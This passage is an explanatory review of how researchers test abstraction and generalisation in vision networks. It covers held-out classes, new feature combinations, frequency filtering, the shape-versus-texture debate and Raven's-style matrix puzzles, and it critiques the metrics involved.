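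A clustering score can also reveal differences between layers that a linear classifier's accuracy does not. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares the two measures layer by layer in a 152-layer ResNet and a ViT. Once the linear classifier's accuracy reaches its maximum, it stays the same in the remaining layers, although the clustering can still change.

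K-means also favours round, compact clusters, so Gerritz and colleagues added a nearest-neighbour score. For each image, they found its k nearest neighbours among the activations, with k equal to the number of images in a class, and calculated the share that belonged to the image's class. The best layer was nearly always the same for both measures.

Nearest-neighbour scores for training classes and held-out classes are not directly comparable, because chance performance depends on the number of classes. With 15 training classes and five held-out classes, activations that carried no information would score about 0.07 on the training classes and 0.20 on the held-out ones. A score of 0.60 is therefore a better result on the training classes. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, it becomes 0.57 for the training classes and 0.50 for the held-out ones.

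The split also affects the result. Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025) used a similar procedure in *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?* but varied the number of training and held-out classes. Most of their images came from dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes that vary in size, rotation and position. Accuracy on the new classes rose with the number of training classes and in most experiments then levelled off. Classes defined by shape were harder to discover than classes defined by position. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy fell as the number of held-out classes grew. An index measured with 15 training classes and five held-out ones therefore can't be compared with one from a different split.

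A high index would not prove that a network had learned an abstraction, either. In their first test on CIFAR-100, Gerritz and colleagues held out sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses. Colour alone would separate many sunflowers from poppies, so a network that encoded little else could still score well above zero. Leaving out a class removes its labels from training, but the test images still contain the surface statistics that go with it.

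### Combining unseen classes, noise and network size

In *A practical generalization metric for deep networks benchmarking*, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2024) added a linear classifier to pretrained networks and fine-tuned both together on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, keeping another 50 classes for testing. They then varied the share of unseen classes in the test data, the amount of noise in the images, and the number of weights in the network. They measured noise by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for an unaltered image and falls towards 0 as noise increases.

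For every setting they calculated two numbers per class. The error term is the generalisation gap on this altered test data. The other term is kappa, a statistic that normally measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. Huang and colleagues apply it to conflicts in a network's output, such as high and nearly equal scores for several classes. For a given class, let a be the number of images with conflicting high scores, d the number with conflicting low scores, and b and c the numbers with a clear answer for and against the class. With N images in total,

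κ = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 − p₂)

p₁ = (a + d)/N

p₂ = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)]/N²

They then take the mean, standard deviation and 10th percentile of each term across classes and add up the six numbers. They use an optimiser to search for the setting that minimises this sum while also favouring more unseen classes, more noise and fewer weights. They call the result the trade-off point. It describes a family of networks of different sizes. They calculated it for five convolutional versions of CLIP and eight versions of EfficientNet, a compact convolutional design.

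| | CLIP, ImageNet | EfficientNet, ImageNet | CLIP, CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | 0.364 | 0.206 | 0.852 | 0.902 |
| Kappa bound | 0.087 | 0.075 | 0.164 | 0.139 |
| Lowest SSIM | 0.779 | 0.891 | 0.824 | 0.976 |
| Largest share of unseen classes | 17.5% | 10.6% | 22.8% | 16.6% |
| Number of weights | 167 million | 23 million | 56 million | 43 million |

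On ImageNet, CLIP tolerated more noise and more unseen classes than EfficientNet, but it had a higher error and needed seven times as many weights. Huang and colleagues conclude that CLIP does not outperform EfficientNet. That conclusion depends on how much each quantity matters to the user, but the metric counts six different quantities equally. For example, a rise of 0.05 in the average error cancels out a fall of 0.05 in the standard deviation of kappa. The paper doesn't justify treating these changes as equivalent. The optimiser can also select a network that doesn't exist, such as an EfficientNet with 23 million weights, a size that none of the eight EfficientNets has.

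Kappa is harder to defend, because Huang and colleagues present it as a measure of the diversity of the test data but calculate it from the network's outputs. If a network tested on 100 images gives 45 clear answers for a class, 45 against it and five conflicts of each type, its kappa is −0.8. Another network might produce 25 of each outcome on the same images, which gives a kappa of 0 even though the diversity of the images is unchanged. A low kappa shows that a network's answers rarely conflict, which can also be true of a network that uses a shortcut.

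Huang and colleagues also used the sign-error to compare their measurements with 23 complexity measures. They state that most of these measures are inconsistent with practice, and count a sign-error above 0.5 as a mismatch. On ImageNet, 30 per cent of the sign-errors were above 0.5 when they varied the noise and 43 per cent when they varied the share of unseen classes. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 100 and 21 per cent. By that criterion, their claim holds in only one of the four comparisons.

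Many of the measures that passed may still be useless, because a sign-error just under 0.5 is little better than a coin flip. But these measures only concern data from the training distribution, so failing to predict errors on noisy images or new classes does not refute them.

*Inside-Out* (2026) proposes a measure based on the inner workings of vision transformers and tests it on images from 11 domains that differ in artistic style, hospital or geographic location. The classes stay the same while their appearance changes, so the measure addresses distribution shift but not unseen classes.

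### Classes that pretraining may have included

Both the separability index and the trade-off metric use pretrained networks, which may have seen the "unseen" classes during pretraining. The problem is most obvious in the ImageNet experiments by Huang and colleagues, since the EfficientNets had already learned to classify ImageNet. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, which probably include most everyday objects. Huang and colleagues recognise the risk and alter the images to create "unseen data or classes". Alterations can produce new images, but cropping or mirroring a picture of a tulip doesn't create a new class.

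Gerritz and colleagues were more careful, choosing the five flowers for their CIFAR-100 test because they found none of them among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. But ImageNet does include one orchid, the yellow lady's slipper, as well as daisies, which could help a network learn about petals in general. Calligraphy is a cleaner test because it is less similar to ImageNet.

Another approach is to measure the distance between old and new classes. Naver Labs Europe's *Concept generalization in visual representation learning* (2021) describes a benchmark that ranks the 21,000 concepts of the full ImageNet collection by how far their meaning is from the usual 1,000 classes. It groups concepts from the ranked list into five levels of 1,000 each, and researchers train a linear classifier on a network's activations for each level. The benchmark only works if the pretraining data are known, so it can't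 show whether a network trained on a huge collection from the web generalizes to new classes.

Even without any overlap, a good score could come from pretraining or fine-tuning. The activations might already have separated the new classes before fine-tuning began. But fine-tuning may also help, since *Fine-Tuning Is Fine If Calibrated* reports that fine-tuning on some classes often improves the features for classes left out of it. The network's accuracy on the left-out classes still drops, mainly because its output scores for them end up on a different scale from those for the fine-tuned classes. Computing the index before and after fine-tuning would show how much each stage contributes.

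Pretraining does not always help. When Vaze and colleagues trained networks to discover new classes defined by the number of objects, a small network starting from random weights scored 67.6 per cent and one starting from DINOv2's weights scored 51.3. Training a network from scratch is also the surest way to keep a class or combination out of its training data, and generated images let researchers control exactly what that data contains.

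### New combinations of familiar features

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) left combinations of features out of training. They were testing a popular idea of the time, that a network would handle new combinations if its representation was disentangled, meaning that each activation tracks one feature, such as size or position. They used variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training can put more or less pressure on these numbers to be disentangled.

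The three dSprites tests increase in difficulty. The easiest, recombination-to-element, divides each of the five features into three ranges, which makes 243 combinations, and leaves only one of them out of training, small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner. Recombination-to-range leaves out every square in the right half of the image but keeps squares on the left and other shapes on the right. In the extrapolation test, no shapes appear in the right half during training.

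All the models could rebuild the missing ellipses, but none could rebuild the missing squares or extrapolate to the right half. Disentanglement made no difference to success, though it changed the errors. Models with entangled representations tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues even gave a decoder the true shape, size, angle and position of each object, and it still failed. They suggest that the models relied on similarity to the training images, which is enough when training leaves out a small range of combinations but not when it leaves out a large one.

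Another task required models to combine features by changing one property of an image to match a second image. The models learned highly disentangled representations, but when a whole range of combinations was left out of training, their reconstruction loss rose from 50 on the training data to 346 on those combinations.

Rebuilding an image is harder than recognising what is in it, and a failure to rebuild it could come from the decoder. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) notes that an encoder can represent a new combination correctly and a later step can still mix it up. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) avoids the decoder by training a classifier on the encoder's output. The following scores are for one type of autoencoder on the task of naming both shape and size, on a scale where guessing gives zero.

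| Dataset | Random test set | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 89.4 | 0.0 |
| 3D Shapes | 99.9 | 14.8 |
| MPI3D | 91.3 | 2.3 |

On a random split of 3D Shapes, which consists of coloured objects in a room, the networks would seem to have learned shape and size almost perfectly. The failure was uneven, though. On MPI3D, the score for shape alone fell only from 90.5 to 89.0, while the score for size fell from 77.4 to 3.7.

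In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), models that divide an image into separate objects passed some recombination-to-range tests that earlier models had failed, but they struggled with shapes at new angles. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the link between disentanglement and success on new combinations as still under debate.

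### More images or more combinations

If the internal format is not decisive, the training data might be. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the number of training images separately from the number of combinations in them. They took two features with n values each, such as colour and shape, and trained the network on only k combinations for each value. With three colours, three shapes and k = 2, the network trains on six of the nine combinations and is tested on naming the colour and shape in the other three.

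Uselis and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet from scratch on several datasets. With n = 3 and k = 2, it was almost perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy on new combinations fell by 27 to 95 per cent for the difficult features. Every dataset also had at least one feature for which accuracy fell by only 3 to 17 per cent. For coloured handwritten digits, accuracy in naming the digit fell by about 78 per cent. These results may overstate the network's ability, because the researchers used test accuracy to choose the best stage of training.

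To test the effect of dataset size, they set k to 1 and increased the number of images fourfold, from 7,500 to 30,000 for some datasets. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones. This is less surprising given that, with k = 1, each colour appears with only one shape, so colour predicts shape perfectly, as in the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues. More images can't make up for missing combinations when the features are completely confounded, but the result is weaker evidence about cases where they are only partly confounded.

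Adding combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

- With less than about 10 per cent of the combinations, the networks learned misleading features and guessed on new combinations.
- With 25 to 75 per cent, a linear classifier could read both features from the activations, but the networks' own accuracy on new combinations was only 60 to 80 per cent.
- With more than 75 per cent, accuracy passed 90 per cent on most datasets.

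In the middle phase, the networks encoded both features but could not reliably use them in new combinations. In the last phase, the arrangement of the activations became close to linearly factored. In a linearly factored arrangement, the vector for a blue circle is the sum of a vector for blue and a vector for circle. Suppose a red square is at (1, 1), a blue square at (5, 1) and a red circle at (1, 4). Going from red to blue adds 4 to the first number, so a blue circle must be at (5, 4), and a classifier can recognize one without having been trained on any.

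Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network's activations are perfectly factored and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that classifies all the others correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. But their networks developed this structure only when trained on more than 75 per cent of the combinations, so the smaller number is enough only for training a classifier on a network that already has the structure.

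Large pretrained networks have part of this structure. When Uselis and colleagues estimated the vectors from two combinations per value, the best network identified some features in new combinations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but was much less accurate on others. CLIP was best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, which is consistent with how DINOv2's activations clustered in the earlier experiment.

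In a sequel, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what must be true of a network that succeeds on new combinations. For red and blue squares and circles, the main requirement is that a linear classifier trained on any three of the four combinations must label the fourth correctly. It must also give the same probabilities for every image, whichever three it trained on. If classifiers trained in the standard way meet both conditions, the activations must be linearly factored, and the change in activations from red to blue must be at right angles to the change from square to circle. The proof relies heavily on the requirement of identical probabilities, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. A network could name every new combination correctly without meeting it.

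They then measured how well a sum of separate feature vectors explains the variation in the relevant activations. The sum explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation for networks from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, against 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. They also trained linear classifiers on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others. Networks whose activations were closer to such a sum did better on the new combinations in all three datasets, and a network with random weights scored lowest on both measures.

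These combinations were new to the classifier, but they may not have been new to networks pretrained on images from the web. The correlation also doesn't establish that the factored structure causes the success, since better pretraining could improve both.

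## Experiments that change the surface of an image and keep its content

Images of a held-out class or combination still have ordinary textures, colours and fine detail, so a network can do well on them without having learned the concept. In other experiments, researchers change these surface statistics in the test images, in ways that would not alter the labels people give them, and measure how much accuracy the network loses. For example, if the red and blue shapes were turned grey, a network that relies on colour would have to guess, while one that relies on shape would be unaffected.

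A network can also lose accuracy because the alteration damaged the content along with the surface, or because the altered images are so unlike the training images that the network fails on them whatever it relied on before. Most disagreements about these experiments are about whether researchers have ruled out these two causes.

### Removing frequencies from images

Jo and Bengio believed they were the first to use Fourier filtering to measure how much networks rely on surface statistics. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry fine detail. For example, a row of eight pixels with the values 21, 19, 21, 19, 81, 79, 81, 79 has an edge in the middle and a slight ripple. Removing the highest frequency, which alternates from one pixel to the next, leaves 20, 20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80,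 80. The edge is intact, but a network that had learned to use the ripple would fail.

Photographs have most of their energy in the low and middle frequencies, so a filter can delete many of the other frequencies and leave the objects recognisable. Jo and Bengio used two filters on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images have 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel. The radial mask keeps only frequencies within a fixed distance of the lowest. They set this distance to 11 for CIFAR-10, which keeps 377 frequencies, and to 4.25 for the simpler house numbers of SVHN, which keeps 61. The random mask deletes each frequency with 10 per cent probability, and they applied the same mask to every image. They showed sample images as evidence that people could still recognise the objects, but did not test this on participants.

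They then trained residual networks with 92 and 200 layers on the original, radially filtered or randomly filtered images, and tested each network on all three versions. These are the test errors of the 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Original | Radial | Random | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% | 18.2 points |
| Radial | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% | 10.7 points |
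| Random | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% | 28.3 points |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 1.9 points |

Jo and Bengio call the largest difference a generalisation gap, although it compares test sets from different distributions. On SVHN it reached 7.9 points.

Damage to the content explains little of the result on CIFAR-10. A network trained on radially filtered images mislabelled only 7.1 per cent of them, so they still contained nearly all the necessary information. The network trained on the original images lost 18 points of accuracy on the filtered ones, and damage accounts for about two of those points. On SVHN, where the filter removed much more, damage accounts for about half of the loss. The network trained on the original digits had an error of 1.9 per cent on originals and 8.3 per cent on filtered digits, while a network trained on filtered digits had an error of 4.9 per cent on them.

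Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. The network trained on radially filtered images had never seen the original photographs, yet it did slightly better on them than on the filtered ones. It had learned from low frequencies alone and could still cope when high frequencies were added, whereas the network trained on both depended on having both.

Network depth hardly affected the size of the differences. With 92 layers, the largest differences for the three single-version training sets were 20.2, 11.5 and 28.3 points, almost the same as with 200 layers.

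Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubt that this network had learned the concepts. They compare this training to adversarial training, in which a network trains on images with small, deliberately misleading changes and becomes robust to those changes but not to others. They suggest that some other alteration might open a new gap, though they did not test this. A small gap shows only that a network does not need the frequencies that these two masks remove.

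Jo and Bengio conclude that the networks of the time were not learning high-level abstractions, but their results do not support so strong a claim. The network trained on the original images still labelled 77 per cent of the radially filtered images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It must have learned something that the filter preserves, which may or may not be the shape of the objects.

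### Setting shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely on texture, a surface statistic that people can see. They first reduced photographs of objects to black silhouettes or outlines. People recognised these much better than CNNs did, but the CNNs could have done worse because such images are so unlike photographs. They therefore made more natural-looking images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

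The experiment started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 images of textures. The textures were close-ups of skin or fur or, for manufactured objects, many copies of the object side by side. Objects and textures were combined using style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until a pretrained network's activations resemble those for the object photograph and the correlations between activations, which ignore position, resemble those for the texture. This produced 1,280 images. Shape and texture belonged to the same category in 80 of them and to different categories in the other 1,200.

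Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network names the shape category for 200 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 600, and something else for 400. Its shape bias is 200/(200 + 600), or 25 per cent, and the other 400 images do not count. Some later work, such as *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), calculates shape bias for each category and reports the median.

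Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50's shape bias was 22.1 per cent, and those of three older CNNs ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent. All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because of their training data, since small patches of an ImageNet photograph are often enough to identify its class. A BagNet, a ResNet modified to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the correct class among its top five answers for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. They then re-rendered ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The top-five accuracy of a BagNet trained and tested on these images was only 10 per cent.

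A ResNet-50 trained further on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, so the texture bias was not built into the network's design. The network was also more accurate on images with noise, low contrast and most other distortions, none of which it had trained on, but less accurate on blurred images. Training on photographs and repainted images together, then on photographs alone, raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1 to 76.7 per cent.

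### Faults in the images and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how Geirhos and colleagues made the conflict images. Style transfer copies more than texture, so an image with the "texture" of a chair can contain recognisable pieces of chairs, as well as their colour. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture fills the whole image and the shape only part of it. Because a CNN adds up local evidence from every position, this gives texture an advantage unrelated to any preference for it. The human participants answered by clicking on small icons of the categories, which may have prompted them to think of shapes.

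Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether people could identify both cues in the conflict images. Their 22 participants named the shape correctly 78 per cent of the time and the texture 42 per cent. The high human shape bias may therefore reflect both a preference for shape and an inability to recognise some of the textures.

Kim and colleagues point out that a rise in shape bias may only mean that a network has become worse at recognising texture, because the score depends only on the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network with 8 per cent shape answers and 2 per cent texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80 and 20 per cent. In their example, they quantised ResNets, reducing the precision of the networks' stored numbers from 32 bits to 2, and shape bias rose while ImageNet accuracy fell.

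The measured shape bias also depends on which labels count as answers. If a network's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and only cat and dog are allowed, its answer is recorded as "cat". With all of ImageNet's classes allowed, CNNs named the shape in 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent, on average. With a restricted list, they named the shape in 20 per cent and the texture in 30 per cent. Applied to these averages, the formula gives a shape bias of 16 per cent with all the classes and 40 per cent with the restricted list.

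Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. The network's sensitivity to each cue is the average of 1/r over the images for that cue, where r is the correct label's position in the network's ranking of all the classes. If the correct label comes first, second and fourth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58.

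Texture made up 49 per cent of an ordinary ResNet-50's total sensitivity, although the network's texture bias on the conflict images was 77 per cent. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues. People's recognition was also better balanced, at 99 per cent for shape and 87 per cent for texture.

Separating the cues has drawbacks. Shape and texture scores come from different categories, so a difference between the scores may partly reflect how hard hourglasses and strawberries are to recognise. Kim and colleagues validated the test by checking that it gave the results they expected from various training methods, which is weak support if those expectations are wrong. Because the cues never disagree, the test measures how well a network can use each one alone, not which one it follows when it has both.

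### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflicts altogether. They weaken one feature of an ordinary photograph and measure how much of its original accuracy a network keeps. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and four alterations:

- Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts global shape, the overall arrangement of the object.
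- Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the outline of an ear.
- A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, weakens texture.
- Conversion to greyscale removes colour.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table gives the share of original accuracy that people and networks kept.

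| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

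The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and that researchers may have mistaken this for a texture bias. In a larger test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88 per cent of classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls.

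The pattern also depended on the task. CNNs trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. Texture may be part of what defines a field, so relying on it in satellite images is not necessarily a shortcut.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that compared complexity measures) distinguishes feature reliance, which is how much a network depends on a feature, from cue preference, which is the feature it follows when features conflict. For example, suppose a network classifies squares and circles by colour whenever an image has any, and otherwise by shape. It follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree, so its shape bias is zero. But it does not need colour, because turning the usual test images grey would raise its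 accuracy from 95 per cent, the rate at which colour predicts the label, to 100 per cent.

The same example shows a weakness of suppression. Scrambling the shapes would leave the network's accuracy at 95 per cent, because it could still use colour. Neither alteration lowers its accuracy, although it always uses one feature or the other. Burgert and colleagues partly address this by also suppressing features in pairs. On ordinary photographs, accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour.

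No alteration isolates a feature perfectly. Shuffling pieces of an image creates artificial edges between them, and smoothing leaves some texture behind. Modern training methods also often cover or mix parts of images, which may prepare a network for shuffled pieces. Modern networks' better scores on local shape could come partly from this training.

### Matching the damage

A more basic problem with comparing shape and texture is that shuffling 36 pieces of an image may damage it more than smoothing its surfaces does, in which case a larger loss of accuracy does not show greater reliance on shape. Burgert and colleagues checked that each alteration changed the intended feature, but Jiang and colleagues show that such checks do not measure damage to the content. For example, moving an image of a cat sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the scores for preserved shape, even though the cat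 is still easy to recognize.

Jiang and colleagues propose a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). They describe each image by the strength of its patterns at several scales in 21 regions, using fixed formulas instead of a trained network. They then find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered images, and use the same combinations for the altered ones. Separability, J, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them:

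SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If an alteration reduces J from 2 to 1.5, its SDI is 0.25. An SDI of zero means the categories are as separable as before.

They weakened texture with a Gaussian blur and shape with a distortion that bends the image like a rubber sheet, each at many strengths. At similar values of SDI, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under the blur than under the distortion. This result reverses the earlier conclusion and suggests that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

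The calibration may not have caused the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both of the main alterations. In a preliminary test at fixed strengths, without matching the SDI, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64.1 per cent of its accuracy under blur and 72.3 per cent under distortion. Blur also weakens edges, so some of the loss may reflect missing shape. The SDI measures only the information its formulas capture, which may differ from what a person or a trained network could use. Jiang and colleagues say their conclusions depend on the alterations, models, dataset and features they chose.

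Human performance is another way to judge the damage. In the study by Burgert and colleagues, suppressing local shape reduced people's accuracy much more than suppressing texture, so the shuffled images were harder. But the basic ResNet-50 trailed people by 49 points when local shape was suppressed and by only 18 when texture was, so the difference in difficulty doesn't fully explain its losses. The artificial edges might explain the rest, if they confuse networks more than they confuse people. Training new networks on each kind of altered image, as Jo and Bengio did, would show how much usable information remains.

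### What the original test still shows

A defender of the cue-conflict test can accept that reliance and preference differ, since the test measured preference. When shape and texture disagreed, the CNNs of 2018 usually classified images by texture, while people usually classified them by shape. Suppression experiments don't contradict this result because they measure reliance.

Faults in the images also cannot explain differences between networks that saw the same images. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent on the same test after training on repainted photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also ran a control with texture-filled silhouettes on a white background. People still favoured shape, and the CNNs still favoured texture, though less strongly, which partly supports the objection about backgrounds. In another control, participants told to ignore shape and answer by texture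 still showed a substantial shape bias. They chose their answers from the same icons, however, so this control cannot rule out the icons' influence.

Part of the dispute is about how to define shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted global shape with local texture, and counted a crowd of bottles as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call some of the same evidence local shape. Both sets of results suggest that a basic ResNet-50 relied heavily on small parts of the image. It kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when the overall arrangement was scrambled, which is hard to reconcile with the older view that CNNs recognise objects by assembling their parts into a whole.

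Researchers continue to use the test, sometimes describing the results more carefully. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still favour texture on a new set of conflict images, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a similar change as a shift in preference rather than a strict reduction in reliance on texture, and cites Burgert and colleagues as the reason for this wording.

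### Scores of more recent models

Some recent models match people on shape bias. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them, with accuracy averaged over 17 sets of altered images.

| | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60% | 78% |
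| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred images | 96% | 72% |

Imagen, an image generator, has an almost perfect shape bias, which some researchers attributed to its learning to generate images. Another possible explanation is that Imagen shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes high frequencies much as Jo and Bengio's radial mask does. Wolff and colleagues tested this explanation by blurring the images they gave to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and its shape bias rose from 60 to 96 per cent without further training.

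OpenCLIP could evidently already recognise the shapes, and researchers can decode shape from the activations of networks whose answers follow texture. A low shape bias therefore doesn't show that a network has failed to learn shape. Blurring images also raises the score by weakening the texture cue, so a high score doesn't prove that a network has learned shape well.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, do the reverse and change the content while keeping the surface. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model earns a point only if it names both objects. The two images contain the same pieces, so ignoring texture cannot raise the score. With nine categories, a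 model that guessed would earn a point about once in 81 tries.

ResNet-50, one of 86 models tested, scored 16.7 per cent. Training on repainted photographs greatly raises shape bias, but it made little or no difference to scores on this task. BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, so clues at the seams between the pieces are not enough to solve the task. The best models came close to human performance, and all of them had been trained either on images without labels or on images paired with text. SigLIP, which was trained on images and text, scored 77.8 per cent, while a vision transformer of the same size trained on labelled images scored 23.6 per cent, even though SigLIP's ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower (75.0 per cent against 76.4).

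## Tests of relations and rules

Altering an image tests only the surface features that researchers chose to alter. A stricter approach is to test the network on a relation, such as whether two objects are the same, or on a rule that a row of figures follows. In a well-designed test of this kind, no single object, colour or texture predicts the answer.

Suppose each image contains two shapes, a square or a circle on the left and a square or a circle on the right, and the label is "same" or "different". If all four combinations are equally common, a network that looks at only one shape will be right half the time, no better than guessing. A network that adds up separate evidence from each shape can't get all four combinations right either. Let a left-hand square score a, a left-hand circle b, a right-hand square c and a right-hand circle d, and let the network answer "same" if the total is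 positive and "different" if it is negative. The two "same" images score a + c and b + d, and the two "different" images score a + d and b + c. Both pairs sum to a + b + c + d, so the "same" scores can't both be positive while the "different" scores are both negative, and the network has to compare the shapes to get all four right.

It could also memorise the four combinations, so a good test uses shapes that the network has never seen.

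### Matrix puzzles

Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s, consists of three-by-three grids of figures, each missing its last figure. The test-taker has to work out the rule behind the grid and pick the missing figure, usually from eight options. For *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) wrote a program that generates such puzzles and trained networks on 1.2 million of them.

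The program first picks between one and four triples, each of a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For example, the triple (progression, shape, number) means that the number of shapes increases from one panel to the next. Another relation is exclusive or, where the third panel has a shape wherever exactly one of the first two panels does. The program then chooses values that obey the triples, gives the remaining attributes constant values or random ones that serve as distractions, and draws the puzzle.

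Barrett and colleagues built every puzzle from known triples, so they could control exactly what was new in the test. Their best network, the Wild Relation Network, compares the panels in pairs and scores each option separately. The table gives its accuracy both on new puzzles of the same kind as its training puzzles and on the test puzzles. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

| What is new in the test puzzles | Training kind | Test puzzles |
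|---|---|---|
| Only the images | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Shades and sizes in between those used in training | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Pairs of familiar triples | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Pairs of familiar attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Triples | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Shades and sizes beyond the range used in training | 69.3% | 17.2% |

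The network could often combine familiar rules in new ways, but it did little better than chance when a familiar relation applied to an attribute for the first time. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who can apply exclusive or to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. Its failure on more extreme shades and sizes is harder to interpret. Those puzzles follow the same rules as the ones with in-between values, so the network may have learned the relation but been unable to perceive the unfamiliar values.

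Training the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, as well as give the answer, raised its accuracy on new pairs of familiar triples from 41.9 to 56.3 per cent. It did not help with values outside the training range, where accuracy went from 17.2 to 15.5 per cent.

Two years later, Jahrens and Martinetz (2020) reached 98.0 per cent on these puzzles in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*. The earlier record they cite, 62.6 per cent, is for puzzles in which only the images are new, so their result doesn't show that they also solved the harder forms of generalisation.

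### Answering without seeing the question

Barrett and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the eight options without the grid. It scored 22.4 per cent, while guessing would score 12.5 per cent, so the options must have contained some clue. A ResNet-50 trained on the whole puzzle scored 42.0 per cent.

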